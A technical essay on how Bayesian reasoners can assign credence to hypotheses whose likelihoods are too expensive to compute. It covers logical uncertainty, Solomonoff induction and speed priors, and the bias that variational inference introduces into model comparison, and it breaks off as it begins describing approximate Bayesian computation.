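# Assigning credence to hypotheses that are too expensive to compute

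## Why updating on evidence requires computations a reasoner may not be able to do

Bayesian reasoners hold beliefs with degrees of confidence, which they revise as evidence comes in. To revise them, they need to know how probable each hypothesis made the evidence. For many good hypotheses, nobody can compute this probability in time. The laws of physics apply to a storm, for example, but no computer can simulate the air molecule by molecule to predict where the storm will be on Thursday. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have all asked how much confidence reasoners should place in a hypothesis they can state but can't compute predictions from, and how to avoid lowering that confidence merely because the predictions take too long to compute.

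A degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, is a credence. Two rules govern credences in most Bayesian theories, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* they go by the names Probabilism and the Principle of Conditionalization. Under Probabilism, credences obey the laws of probability, so that those in a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1. Under Conditionalization, a reasoner who receives new evidence drops every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule follows from the two. For hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ and evidence $E$,

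$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the credence afterwards. $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. With two hypotheses, the rule is easier to use when written in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, so if the evidence is three times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis triple.

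Bayes' theorem uses likelihoods but doesn't provide a way to compute them. Einstein's general relativity entails that the Sun bends passing light, and when two expeditions observed the bending during the eclipse of 1919, physicists rightly became more confident in the theory. But someone first had to derive the bending from the theory. For a storm, nobody can carry out that derivation. A single missing likelihood also leaves every posterior undetermined, because the theorem's denominator adds up the likelihoods of all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The odds between any two hypotheses with known likelihoods can still be computed.

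In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) argues that a reasoner can know exactly how a hypothesis generates its observations without knowing the likelihoods. For example, an investor may understand a company's accounts, its managers' reporting choices and its auditor's procedure, and still not know how probable the published figures are if the company is sound or if it is failing. Liu models the generating process as a circuit that takes the true state and a string of random bits and outputs a signal. Running the circuit once is quick, but the likelihood of a signal given a state is the fraction of possible random strings that produce it. With 300 random bits, there are already more strings to check than there are atoms in the observable universe.

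Cleverer methods do not avoid this problem in general. Suppose a reasoner should carry an umbrella whenever the credence in rain exceeds one half. Liu's proof uses a signal after which that credence should be, with illustrative numbers, $0.4(1-z) + 0.6z$, where $z$ is the fraction of inputs on which some logical circuit outputs 1. The reasoner must then determine whether $z$ exceeds one half, and computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can do this for arbitrary circuits. If they are right, a fast method for choosing the best action after every signal exists only where one action is best in every state, so that the reasoner could ignore the signal. The result holds even with only two possible signals. Finding a nearly best action is no easier if the guarantee must hold after every signal and must improve on always taking the same action. A reasoner who needs only good results on average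 can run the process many times and count the outcomes, provided there are few enough possible signals. These are worst-case results, so they rule out a single fast method for every process but leave open whether particular processes, such as audits, are hard. For a detailed simulation of a storm, even a single run may take too long.

### Logical omniscience

Textbook accounts can ignore the computation that likelihoods require because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This assumption follows from Probabilism. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and credences across all the possibilities sum to 1, so every logical truth must have credence 1, however long its proof.

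*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes empirical from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running a program you know. If you are unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss you did not see, your uncertainty is empirical, and thinking will not remove it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and you have not done the calculation, your uncertainty is logical, and you can remove it by thought alone.

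The ordinary laws of probability cannot represent the second kind. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from "1 + 1 = 2", since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A consequence can never be less probable than what it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that this is odd advice, because someone obliged to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking's paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) begins by quoting Savage's remark.

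Soares and Fallenstein give a physical example in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, a programme of work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of reliable AI. A black box has one chute at the top and two at the bottom. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device, carries a ball from the top chute to one of the bottom two. A reasoner who does not know which machine the box contains has ordinary empirical uncertainty about where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory implies that learning the machine's design removes this uncertainty. But a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, may have the complete blueprint and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will take, because there are too many levers to follow. Soares and Fallenstein hold that almost all practical reasoning is like this, and it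 is hard to disagree, since anyone considering what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do knows the design but not the outcome.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Most work on logical uncertainty is about what probability to give the output of a computation, such as that a digit is a 7 or that a ball will drop to the left. A scientist weighing a theory wants to know what credence to give a hypothesis whose predictions are such outputs.

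It is often obvious what probability to give a computation's output. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) observes that most people asked for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi will give each of the ten possibilities a credence of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. Fitting that 1/10 into a theory is less straightforward, as an argument in the Alignment Forum's entry on logical uncertainty shows. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.5 to the digit being even and 0.5 to its being odd. One of these claims is a logical falsehood, and a logical falsehood implies everything, including that the reasoner will win a billion dollars. A bet on the parity therefore appears to be worth at least half a billion dollars. Nobody reasons like that, because nobody can use an implication before finding it, but a theory of bounded credence still has to explain which implications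 count before anyone has found them.

Suppose the reasoner has two hypotheses about the machine inside the box, that it follows blueprint A or that it follows blueprint B. A is deterministic but far too intricate to trace, while B is simple and drops the ball left at random half the time. The ball comes out on the left, and the reasoner must decide how much to raise or lower the credence in A.

A reasoner who can't compute A's output can assign it a probability instead. If the reasoner thinks A is equally likely to send the ball left or right, A gets a likelihood of 0.5, the same as B, and the credences don't change. Suppose the ball is then dropped ten times from the same starting position and comes out on the left every time. Multiplying 0.5 for each drop gives A a likelihood of $0.5^{10}$, about 0.001, which is again the same as B. But A is deterministic, so it sends every ball the same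 way as the first. The right likelihood for the whole series is therefore 0.5, and the odds of A against B should rise by a factor of about 500. Although 0.5 is a reasonable probability for each output alone, updating correctly requires a joint probability for all of A's outputs, which is much harder to supply for an intricate theory than a guess about each one.

### Ten events, four predictions

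Suppose a reasoner gives two hypotheses a prior probability of 0.5 each and then observes ten events. The first hypothesis assigns each event a probability of 0.9, but the reasoner has time to compute only four of these predictions. The second assigns 0.5 to those four events and 0.7 to the other six, and the reasoner can compute all ten. If the events are independent under each hypothesis, the likelihood of the second is $0.5^4 \times 0.7^6$, or about 0.0074. The likelihood the reasoner calculates for the first depends on the probabilities it uses in place of the six predictions it couldn't compute.

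| Entry for each of the six missing predictions | Likelihood of the expensive hypothesis | Its posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.9^4 \times 0.5^6 \approx 0.0103$ | about 0.58 |
| 0.9, the value a full computation would give | $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ | about 0.98 |

Entering zero for a likelihood the reasoner has not computed treats the evidence as impossible under the hypothesis. This serious mistake is easy to build into a program by having it discard any hypothesis whose likelihood it cannot compute before the deadline. The mistake is also irreversible under Bayes' rule, because no later evidence can raise a credence of 0.

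Filling in 0.5 for the six probabilities the reasoner had no time to compute biases the result against the expensive hypothesis, even though 0.5 seems neutral. On the four events where the reasoner could compare the two hypotheses, the evidence favours the expensive one by $(0.9/0.5)^4$, about 10.5 to 1. The six fill-ins multiply those odds by $(0.5/0.7)^6$, about 0.13, which leaves the expensive hypothesis only slightly ahead, at 1.4 to 1. The error grows with each further event of the same kind. A seventh fill-in would bring the expensive hypothesis's posterior just below one half, and twenty would bring it to about 0.01, although each of those events would have counted in its favour if the reasoner had been able to compute everything.

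The 0.5 is a poor guess in any case, since all four computed predictions came out at 0.9. Those four may have been the easy ones, which is a reason for caution but not for 0.5. The reasoner could also leave the six events out of the comparison, but that would ignore what the easier-to-compute hypothesis got right.

### Believing physics while using something simpler

The same problem arises with any theory that a reasoner accepts but cannot apply. In the LessWrong post *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) considers an agent that has learned some laws of physics and then meets a situation too complicated to predict with them. The agent has to use a simplified model, but it should keep believing the laws and not conclude that the situation violates them, even if its best model has nothing to do with physics. Manfred was looking for a practical analogue of universal induction,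 Solomonoff's method of predicting with a weighted mixture of all programs, and left the problem open.

It is a real problem because standard Bayesian theory uses one set of numbers for two jobs. Credences measure how likely each hypothesis is to be true. They are also the weights for averaging the hypotheses' predictions into a forecast:

$$P(\text{next} \mid E) = \sum_i P(\text{next} \mid H_i, E)\,P(H_i \mid E)$$

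A reasoner who has a credence of 0.98 in physics but cannot calculate what physics predicts for tomorrow is missing almost all of the weighted sum that would give the forecast. It is then sensible to forecast with a model that is easier to compute. But it would be a mistake to treat that model's weight in the forecast as a credence that the model is true, or to count its successes as evidence against a theory whose predictions were never calculated.

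If the reasoner knows that the simple model approximates physics, the model's success seems to be no evidence against physics, because the model summarises what physics implies. But a learner that starts with only a list of hypotheses does not have this knowledge. The simple model's forecast also leaves out some of the uncertainty the reasoner should have. Manfred notes that if folk physics gives a flipped coin a 50% chance of heads, that figure is uncertainty within the model, and the reasoner must add the uncertainty between models that comes from using a rough one.

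*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats these difficulties as common to any agent smaller than the world it lives in. It contrasts a player who can hold an entire video game in his head with an agent inside its environment, which cannot store an exact model of that environment, let alone work out every consequence. Such an agent has to use models at several levels of detail and decide when to switch to a finer one. The models will sometimes contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, since the coarse models are approximations, or it may mean that one of the models needs revising, and ordinary probability theory offers little help in telling which.

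An agent of this kind may also lack the true hypothesis. Bayesian theorists often assume realizability, meaning that the process generating the observations has at least some prior probability. Without this assumption, Demski and Garrabrant warn, credences can swing back and forth forever and need not match the frequency of events. For example, a reasoner might watch flips of a fair coin and consider only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 60% of the time or that tails does. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the reasoner never settles on either.

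Having the right hypothesis on the list but being unable to compute it is a different problem from not having it on the list. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, an agent could know the true physics and the exact starting conditions and still be able to infer only roughly what follows. In one respect this is worse, because Bayesian updating still limits prediction error when the truth is absent. Suppose we measure error by log loss, the base-2 logarithm of 1 over the probability given to what happened. If a hypothesis has a prior of 0.5, the reasoner's total loss over any run of events will be at most one bit more than that hypothesis's own, because the reasoner's mixture always includes half of whatever probability the hypothesis assigned. If the reasoner hasn't computed a hypothesis, it has no probability from that hypothesis to include in the mixture, even if the hypothesis is true.

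## Universal induction with a limit or a penalty on running time

A mixture never does much worse than any hypothesis it includes, which suggests including every hypothesis that a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff worked out how to do this in 1964. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer, and feed it coin flips as its program. The probability that its output begins with the data $x$ is

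$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because one more coin has to land the right way, so a program has about a thousand times the weight of one 10 bits longer. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the reasoner divides $M(x1)$, the value for the data followed by a 1, by $M(x)$.

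Programs that start with the same instructions and then process different random bits behave together like one probabilistic hypothesis, so $M$ is also a mixture of all computable probabilistic hypotheses. Its most important property is dominance, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, writes as

$$M(x) \geq c_\mu\,\mu(x)$$

for every computable hypothesis $\mu$ and every $x$, where the constant $c_\mu$ depends on the hypothesis but not on the data. In log loss, this means that $M$ never falls more than $\log_2(1/c_\mu)$ bits behind $\mu$, which is roughly the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, a reasoner who starts out ignorant of it loses about 1,000 bits in total. Over a million observations, that is a thousandth of a bit each.

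$M$'s predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever computable process generates the data. This guarantee allows exceptions, and Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found that the predictions can fail to converge on particular random sequences of fair coin flips. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends their result to a wider class of data-generating processes.

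Nobody can compute $M$, because nobody can determine which programs belong in the sum. A reasoner can run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight when its output begins with $x$. The running total rises towards $M(x)$, but some programs run forever without printing anything, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that will eventually print $x$. The reasoner therefore never knows how much of the total is missing. Predictions are even less secure, since each is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the totals so far are 0.010 for $x1$ and 0.020 for $x$, so the estimated probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.5. A newly found program with a weight of 0.005 lowers this to 0.4 if it continues the data with a 0, and raises it to 0.6 if it continues with a 1.

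### Two demands that no predictor can meet

A different formula would not help, because no computable predictor can eventually learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

The proof constructs, for any computable predictor, a sequence of bits that defeats it. Each step computes the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, then makes that bit 0 if the probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable, since anyone with the predictor's code can generate it. But the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit per observation, while the program that generates the sequence has no loss.

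Solomonoff's method meets the first demand but not the second. Sterkenburg argues that we cannot get around this by adding up weights for a while and predicting from the totals so far, because someone has to decide when to stop adding. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program could make it, the procedure still cannot be computed.

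### Dropping programs that run too long

The simplest way to make universal induction finite is to set a time limit and ignore any program that exceeds it. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an online post on induction with limited resources, describes this as changing the hypotheses considered from all programs to all programs that finish in time. A correct program that runs too slowly gets a permanent weight of zero, so the reasoner can no longer assume realizability.

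A fixed limit also eventually excludes every program. A program prints at most one symbol per step, so none can print more than a million bits within a limit of a million steps. The limit therefore has to grow with the data, and the reasoner has to choose how fast. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) discusses a predictor of this kind that Vladimir Vovk designed in 1989. Its user fixes in advance how fast a hypothesis's running time may grow with the length of the data, for example as the square. The predictor then runs in polynomial time, which means its own running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. It learns the sufficiently simple hypotheses that stay within the allowance, but it misses many that need a larger polynomial allowance.

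Even with a strict limit on running time, there are too many programs to run. There are about $2^{41}$ strings of up to 40 bits, and a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, could run all of them for a million steps each in about two seconds. For strings of up to 80 bits, the length of ten typed characters, the same job would take about 77,000 years.

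The LessWrong post *Efficient Induction* rejects the argument that slow hypotheses should be discarded because nobody can use them to predict. The running time of a physical theory depends on the size of the universe it describes, so a limit on running time also limits how large a universe the reasoner can believe in, and a shortage of computers on Earth is a poor reason to conclude that there are few galaxies.

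Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal under some choice of universal computer and limits. Saying that a time-limited method approximates the ideal therefore does not help anyone decide which slow hypotheses to give up.

### Charging for time

A gentler rule keeps slow programs but gives them less weight. The computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a cost that adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. The Levin complexity of some data is the lowest such cost among the programs that print it:

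$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time adds as much to the cost as one more bit of program.

Schmidhuber (2000), in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, turned this idea into a prior. He started from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, it runs every program of length up to $i$ for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and shorter programs get more of the time. A program prints $x$ by phase $i$ exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most $i$. The speed prior is

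$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $p \to_i x$ means that $p$ prints $x$ in phase $i$. Each phase counts half as much as the previous one. Schmidhuber chose these weights to satisfy a postulate, that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than $t$ steps to compute should be inversely proportional to $t$.

This formula penalizes length twice. A program first contributes in the phase $i$ equal to its Levin cost, so the factor $2^{-i}$ already penalizes its length, and the inner sum then multiplies by $2^{-|p|}$ again. Filan and colleagues show that the speed prior is, up to a constant factor, the sum of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p,x)$. They propose a variant that penalizes length once, with weights of $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$.

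The choice of rule can change which of two programs receives more credence. Suppose two programs reproduce the data so far. Program A is 200 bits long and takes $2^{20}$ steps, while program B is 150 bits long and takes $2^{100}$ steps.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | $2^{-200}$ | $2^{-150}$ | B ahead by 50 bits |
| Limit of $2^{60}$ steps | $2^{-200}$ | 0 | B excluded |
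| Length charged once, plus time | $2^{-220}$ | $2^{-250}$ | A ahead by 30 bits |
| Speed prior: length charged twice, plus time | $2^{-420}$ | $2^{-400}$ | B ahead by 20 bits |

The penalty for B's running time is 100 bits, which divides its weight by about $10^{30}$. If B predicts each new observation with certainty and a fast hypothesis of the same length treats the observations as coin flips, B gains one bit on the fast hypothesis per observation and offsets the penalty after about a hundred observations. Even if every observation takes another $2^{100}$ steps, the penalty reaches only 110 bits after a thousand observations.

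But the reasoner must run B to learn what it predicts. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, $2^{100}$ steps take about 40,000 years. Until someone has done the calculation, B cannot gain any of the bits that would offset its penalty. This also assumes that the reasoner already knows B, which FAST would reach only in phase 250, after more than $10^{75}$ steps.

The penalty does give the mixture a known margin of error. A reasoner who stops FAST after phase $k$ has missed at most $2^{-k}$ of the speed prior's total weight, whereas the weight missing from a partial calculation of $M$ is unknown. The guarantee on predictions still holds in a weaker form. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, a program that generates the data has a weight of at least $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$, so the mixture's total log loss is at most that program's Levin cost. For any fixed pattern that a program can generate in polynomial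 time, the number of wrong guesses grows only with the logarithm of the length of the data.

These priors are still slow to calculate, because a long string of data has a tiny weight and the part left out of the calculation must be small relative to that weight. Filan and colleagues' methods take exponential time for the speed prior and doubly exponential time for their variant. They also use Putnam's construction to prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time. If one could, it would be possible to generate in polynomial time a sequence that its predictor gets wrong at every step, but both priors make few errors on every sequence that can be generated in polynomial time. More generally, a method that learns every pattern computable within some limit must itself use more computation than that limit allows.

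### Whether slowness is evidence against a hypothesis

The speed prior gives slow programs less probability, so anyone who adopts it as a statement of belief must think that the world is more likely to be quick to compute. *Efficient Induction* offers a reason to think so. People who use Solomonoff's prior leave out uncomputable hypotheses because everything observed so far seems to be computable. The extended Church–Turing thesis is the stronger claim that a computer can simulate any physical process in polynomial time. Physics also seems to be local, meaning that what happens at a point depends only on its surroundings, so the work of updating a simulated world should grow only in proportion to its size. If experience justifies leaving out uncomputable hypotheses, it may also justify giving more probability to hypotheses that are quick to compute.

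The strength of the preference depends on the form of the penalty. The post first considers a hypothesis that lists the universe's initial state bit by bit, and notes that belief in a large universe would then require an enormous amount of evidence. A universe with $10^{80}$ particles would have a penalty of at least $10^{80}$ bits. If a short program generates the initial state and the penalty is logarithmic, doubling the size of the universe adds one bit, and multiplying the running time by $10^{80}$ adds about 266.

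A commenter on *Efficient Induction* nonetheless called the speed prior "flat-out falsified" by the amount of computation physics requires. This seems too strong as far as the size of the universe is concerned. A rival program could simulate only the Earth and fake the night sky. The Earth has about $10^{50}$ of the observable universe's roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so this could cut running time by a factor of $10^{30}$, which the speed prior counts as about 100 bits. But 100 bits is about a dozen characters of code, and faking every telescope image consistently would almost certainly take more extra code than that.

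Quantum mechanics is a much harder case. The straightforward way to simulate $n$ interacting two-state particles on an ordinary computer keeps track of $2^n$ numbers, and no known general method avoids exponential growth. For 100 particles, the logarithmic penalty is about 100 bits. A glass of water contains about $10^{25}$ molecules, so the penalty for simulating it exactly would be at least about $10^{25}$ bits, and no experiment on the water could supply that much evidence. Physicists still believe that quantum mechanics applies to the water, and they would be wrong to abandon that belief if they learned that nobody will ever find a faster simulation.

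Schmidhuber used the speed prior to predict that large-scale quantum computers would not work well, and that apparently random events such as the decay of neutrons come from a fast pseudorandom generator. He also inferred that the universe has a probability of at most $2^{-n}$ of lasting $2^n$ times as long as it already has. These predictions are a strength of the prior as a claim about the world because they make it testable, and a large quantum computer that worked as designed would count against it.

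*Efficient Induction* instead measures running time on a quantum computer. Simulating the water then takes time roughly in proportion to the number of molecules and the number of time steps. With $10^{20}$ steps, the penalty would be around 150 bits. This keeps the penalty from ruling out quantum mechanics, but it also shows how much the penalty depends on the choice of machine. Changing from one universal computer to another changes program lengths by at most a constant, but it can change the time penalty without bound if quantum computers are exponentially faster at some tasks. The extended thesis has already needed one revision to accommodate a successful theory, and it may need another. So there is some case for a mild penalty, measured on the most powerful kind of machine that physics allows, but not for penalizing a theory for how long it takes to run on present-day computers.

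### A belief about the world or a budget for the reasoner

A penalty on running time can also guide a search through programs, and this use makes no claim about the world. Levin complexity first arose in such a method, now known as Levin search, which Schmidhuber describes for problems whose solutions are easy to check. The method gives each program $q$ a probability $P(q)$ and sets a total time $T$. Each program runs for at most $P(q)\,T$ steps, and if none of them solves the problem, $T$ doubles. A program of length $l$ with probability $2^{-l}$ that needs $t$ steps can finish once $T$ reaches $2^l t$. The logarithm of this time, $l + \log_2 t$, is the program's Levin complexity. In a search, it measures how long it takes to reach the program, and a high value is a reason to try other programs first.

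In a piece for Serious Science, Schmidhuber described the speed prior as a way of translating resource limitations into prior probabilities. Whether that is legitimate depends on whose resources are limited. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a hypothetical "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes with FAST and has finite resources, so universes that appear only in late phases are less likely to exist. Someone who believes this has a reason to give slow hypotheses less credence. But if the limits are the reasoner's own, they affect only which hypotheses are worth running.

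A faster computer should change how a reasoner allocates computing time, but not what the reasoner believes about the world. On a machine a thousand times faster, the reasoner can run programs that were previously too slow by up to about 10 bits (a factor of a thousand), but the laws of physics are no likelier to be fast to compute than before. A reasoner who wants to avoid penalising theories for being hard to run can therefore keep two numbers for each theory, a credence and a priority for computing time, and let computing limits affect only the priority. This prevents an unjustified loss of credence, but it doesn't supply the likelihood of the data under a theory that is too slow to run.

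### Repairing an imperfect model by listing its errors

In all the sums above, a program counts only if its output matches the data exactly. Manfred considers running a time-limited version on the largest available supercomputer to predict share prices from the last 50 years of data. It would find nothing useful, because programs that reproduce 50 years of prices exactly are extremely rare. Forecasters instead smooth the data, set some of it aside as noise and use models that are known to be imperfect.

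Manfred's proposal brings imperfect models into the mixture by attaching a list of their mistakes. If a model predicts most of the data correctly, a program can run the model and then flip the bits that the list marks as wrong, which makes the output exact. Suppose the data contain $N$ bits, the model gets a proportion $P$ of them wrong, and the list divides the data into chunks of $L$ bits. Manfred puts the cost of the list at

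$$\frac{N}{L}\log_2(PL) + NP\log_2 L$$

The first term is for the number of errors in each chunk and the second is for their positions. With a million bits of data, an error rate of 1% and chunks of 1,000 bits, the list is about 103,000 bits long. The repaired model is therefore a shorter description than the raw data if the model's own code is shorter than about 900,000 bits.

Manfred presents the formula as an upper limit, but it is too low when chunks are so short that they average about one error each. With chunks of 100 bits, it gives about 66,000 bits, but any list that can describe every possible placement of 10,000 errors among a million bits needs about 81,000. The formula doesn't count the bits needed to record that some chunks contain several errors and others none.

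The minimum of 81,000 bits is almost exactly the log loss of a hypothesis on which each of the model's outputs has a 1% chance of being wrong. Listing the errors efficiently therefore turns a model that makes definite predictions into a probabilistic one. If the model is wrong about the next bit, the program needs another entry in the list, which adds about 6.6 bits under an efficient code. The odds that the model is right are then 99 to 1, which matches its record. Manfred's chunks of 1,000 add about 10 bits per error and give odds of about 1,000 to 1, which is overconfident.

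A simplified model's error rate has to come from experience. Manfred first hoped to estimate the model's accuracy from the amount of information it discards, but gave up the idea because a model that discards very little can still be badly wrong. For example, a small difference in starting conditions can send a hurricane along a different route. Manfred also suggests predicting a processed version of the data, such as a smoothed curve, when a simple model fits that version better.

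Error lists let a reasoner use a fast model without treating it as exact, but they don't help it assign credence to an error-free theory that is too slow to run. Suppose that exact physics would have predicted all million bits, at $2^{100}$ steps per bit. Its penalty for running time would be about 120 bits, while the fast model's errors would add 81,000, so physics would have the lower total even if its program were 80,000 bits longer. But the reasoner can't run physics, and sees only a fast model that is right 99% of the time. It can't tell from the list of 10,000 errors whether they are noise or whether physics would have predicted every one.

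## How approximate inference favours models that are easy to approximate

Statisticians can usually run their models, but they often can't compute how probable a model makes the data. A model of an epidemic, for example, contains unknown quantities such as the infection rate and the day each person fell ill. The probability the model gives the data, called the marginal likelihood or the evidence, is an average over all the values these quantities could take, weighted by their prior probabilities. It takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule when the hypotheses are whole models. Statisticians usually quote its natural logarithm, so a difference of 1 between two models changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

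A model's marginal likelihood is an average that can have too many terms to add up. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2018), in *Variational Inference*, give the example of sorting $n$ data points into $K$ clusters whose centres are unknown. The sum runs over every way of assigning points to clusters, so it has $K^n$ terms, or $10^{100}$ for 100 points and 10 clusters. Statisticians therefore approximate the sum, and on small problems they can compare the approximation with the exact answer. The error varies between models, so a model can lose credence simply because it is harder to approximate than its rivals.

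### The variational bound and its gap

Write $x$ for the data and $z$ for the unknown quantities, whose posterior distribution is $p(z \mid x)$. Variational inference replaces this posterior with a simpler distribution $q(z)$, chosen from some convenient family to be as close to the posterior as possible. The size of the resulting error follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$ for every value of $z$. Take the logarithm of both sides and average over values of $z$ drawn from $q$. The left side doesn't depend on $z$, so it stays the same. Adding and subtracting $\log q(z)$ on the right then gives

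$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)]}_{\text{lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z) - \log p(z \mid x)]}_{\text{gap}}$$

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they are identical. A computer can estimate the first term without knowing the marginal likelihood, and maximising that term brings $q$ as close to the posterior as the family allows.

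Many researchers use the bound in place of the log marginal likelihood when they compare models. Suppose model A has a log marginal likelihood of −100 and a gap of 8, while model B has −103 and a gap of 1. The data support A about 20 times as strongly as B, since $e^3 \approx 20$. But the bounds are −108 for A and −104 for B, which puts B ahead by a factor of about 55. If the models have equal priors, A's credence should be 0.95, but a reasoner who treats the bounds as exact will give it 0.02.

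A's handicap comes from the shape of its posterior. Most users of variational inference choose the mean-field family, which treats the unknown quantities as independent, so it fits poorly when they are strongly dependent given the data. In the clustering example, the cluster labels are arbitrary, so a ten-cluster model has 10! equally good labelings of the same solution, and its posterior has a separate peak for each. If the peaks don't overlap, an approximation that fits one of them perfectly still has a gap of $\ln 10!$, about 15.1. With two clusters the gap is about 0.7, so ranking by the bound handicaps the ten-cluster model by a factor of about 1.8 million relative to the two-cluster model. Adding $\ln K!$ to the bound of a model with $K$ clusters corrects this error, but most gaps have no such formula.

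Blei and colleagues write that choosing models by the bound sometimes works in practice but "is not justified in theory". A lower bound can show that a model has at least a certain level of support, but a low bound doesn't show that the model is poorly supported, because its true support may be much higher.

### Estimates drawn towards settings where the bound is tight

The gap causes the same trouble within a single model when a statistician uses the bound to estimate a setting such as a noise level. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, studied this in models simple enough to analyse by hand. Variational expectation maximisation alternates between fitting $q$ to the current settings and changing the settings to raise the bound. When the bound stops rising, a further change in the settings could still raise the log marginal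 likelihood if it increased the gap by the same amount. The estimates therefore move away from the best-supported values towards values where the gap is smaller.

A small example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a hidden quantity changes by a random step each day, with a variance of 0.1, and each daily measurement adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The statistician knows the variance of the measurement errors and wants to estimate the variance of the steps. Exact calculation is possible here, and with enough data it gives 0.1. The mean-field approximation treats each day's hidden value as independent of the day before, which is less wrong if the steps are large. Maximising its bound gives an estimate of about 0.44. The average figures for a series of 1,000 days are as follows.

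| Variance of the steps | Log marginal likelihood, relative to the true setting | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | 0 | 214 | −214 |
| 0.44 | −47 | 120 | −167 |

The data favour the true value by a factor of $e^{47}$, but the bound favours the false one by the same factor. Collecting more data does not help, because the gap grows in proportion to the length of the series. In *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Cheema proves a related result for models in which the hidden quantity follows an unknown function, and concludes that avoiding excessive bias in this kind of noise estimate requires a better approximation than mean-field.

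Turner and Sahani also found that variational methods fail to carry uncertainty forward in time, and that the reported uncertainty may be smallest where the approximation is worst. This happens in the example too. With a step variance of 1, the mean-field variance for a given day's hidden value is 0.33, about three quarters of the correct 0.45. With a step variance of 0.01, the mean-field variance is 0.005, a tenth of the correct 0.05.

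Their most surprising finding was that a simple approximation such as mean-field can produce less bias than a more elaborate one that keeps some of the links between days. This is because the bias depends on how the gap changes between settings. An approximation that is equally bad everywhere subtracts the same amount from every setting and leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas a better approximation that is very good for some settings and mediocre for others distorts it. The same holds for comparisons between models. In the earlier example, A would have kept its lead over B if both gaps had been 8.

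### Simulating and keeping the runs that resemble the data

Variational inference needs a formula for $p(x,z)$. In some fields researchers can simulate the data but have no such formula. Population geneticists, for example, can simulate how genes pass down a family tree, but the likelihood of a genetic sample is a sum over all the trees that could have produced it. They developed approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, for such cases. Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, describe the basic procedure:

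1. Draw values for the unknown quantities from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with those values.
3. Keep the values if the simulated dataset is close enough to the real one, and discard them otherwise.

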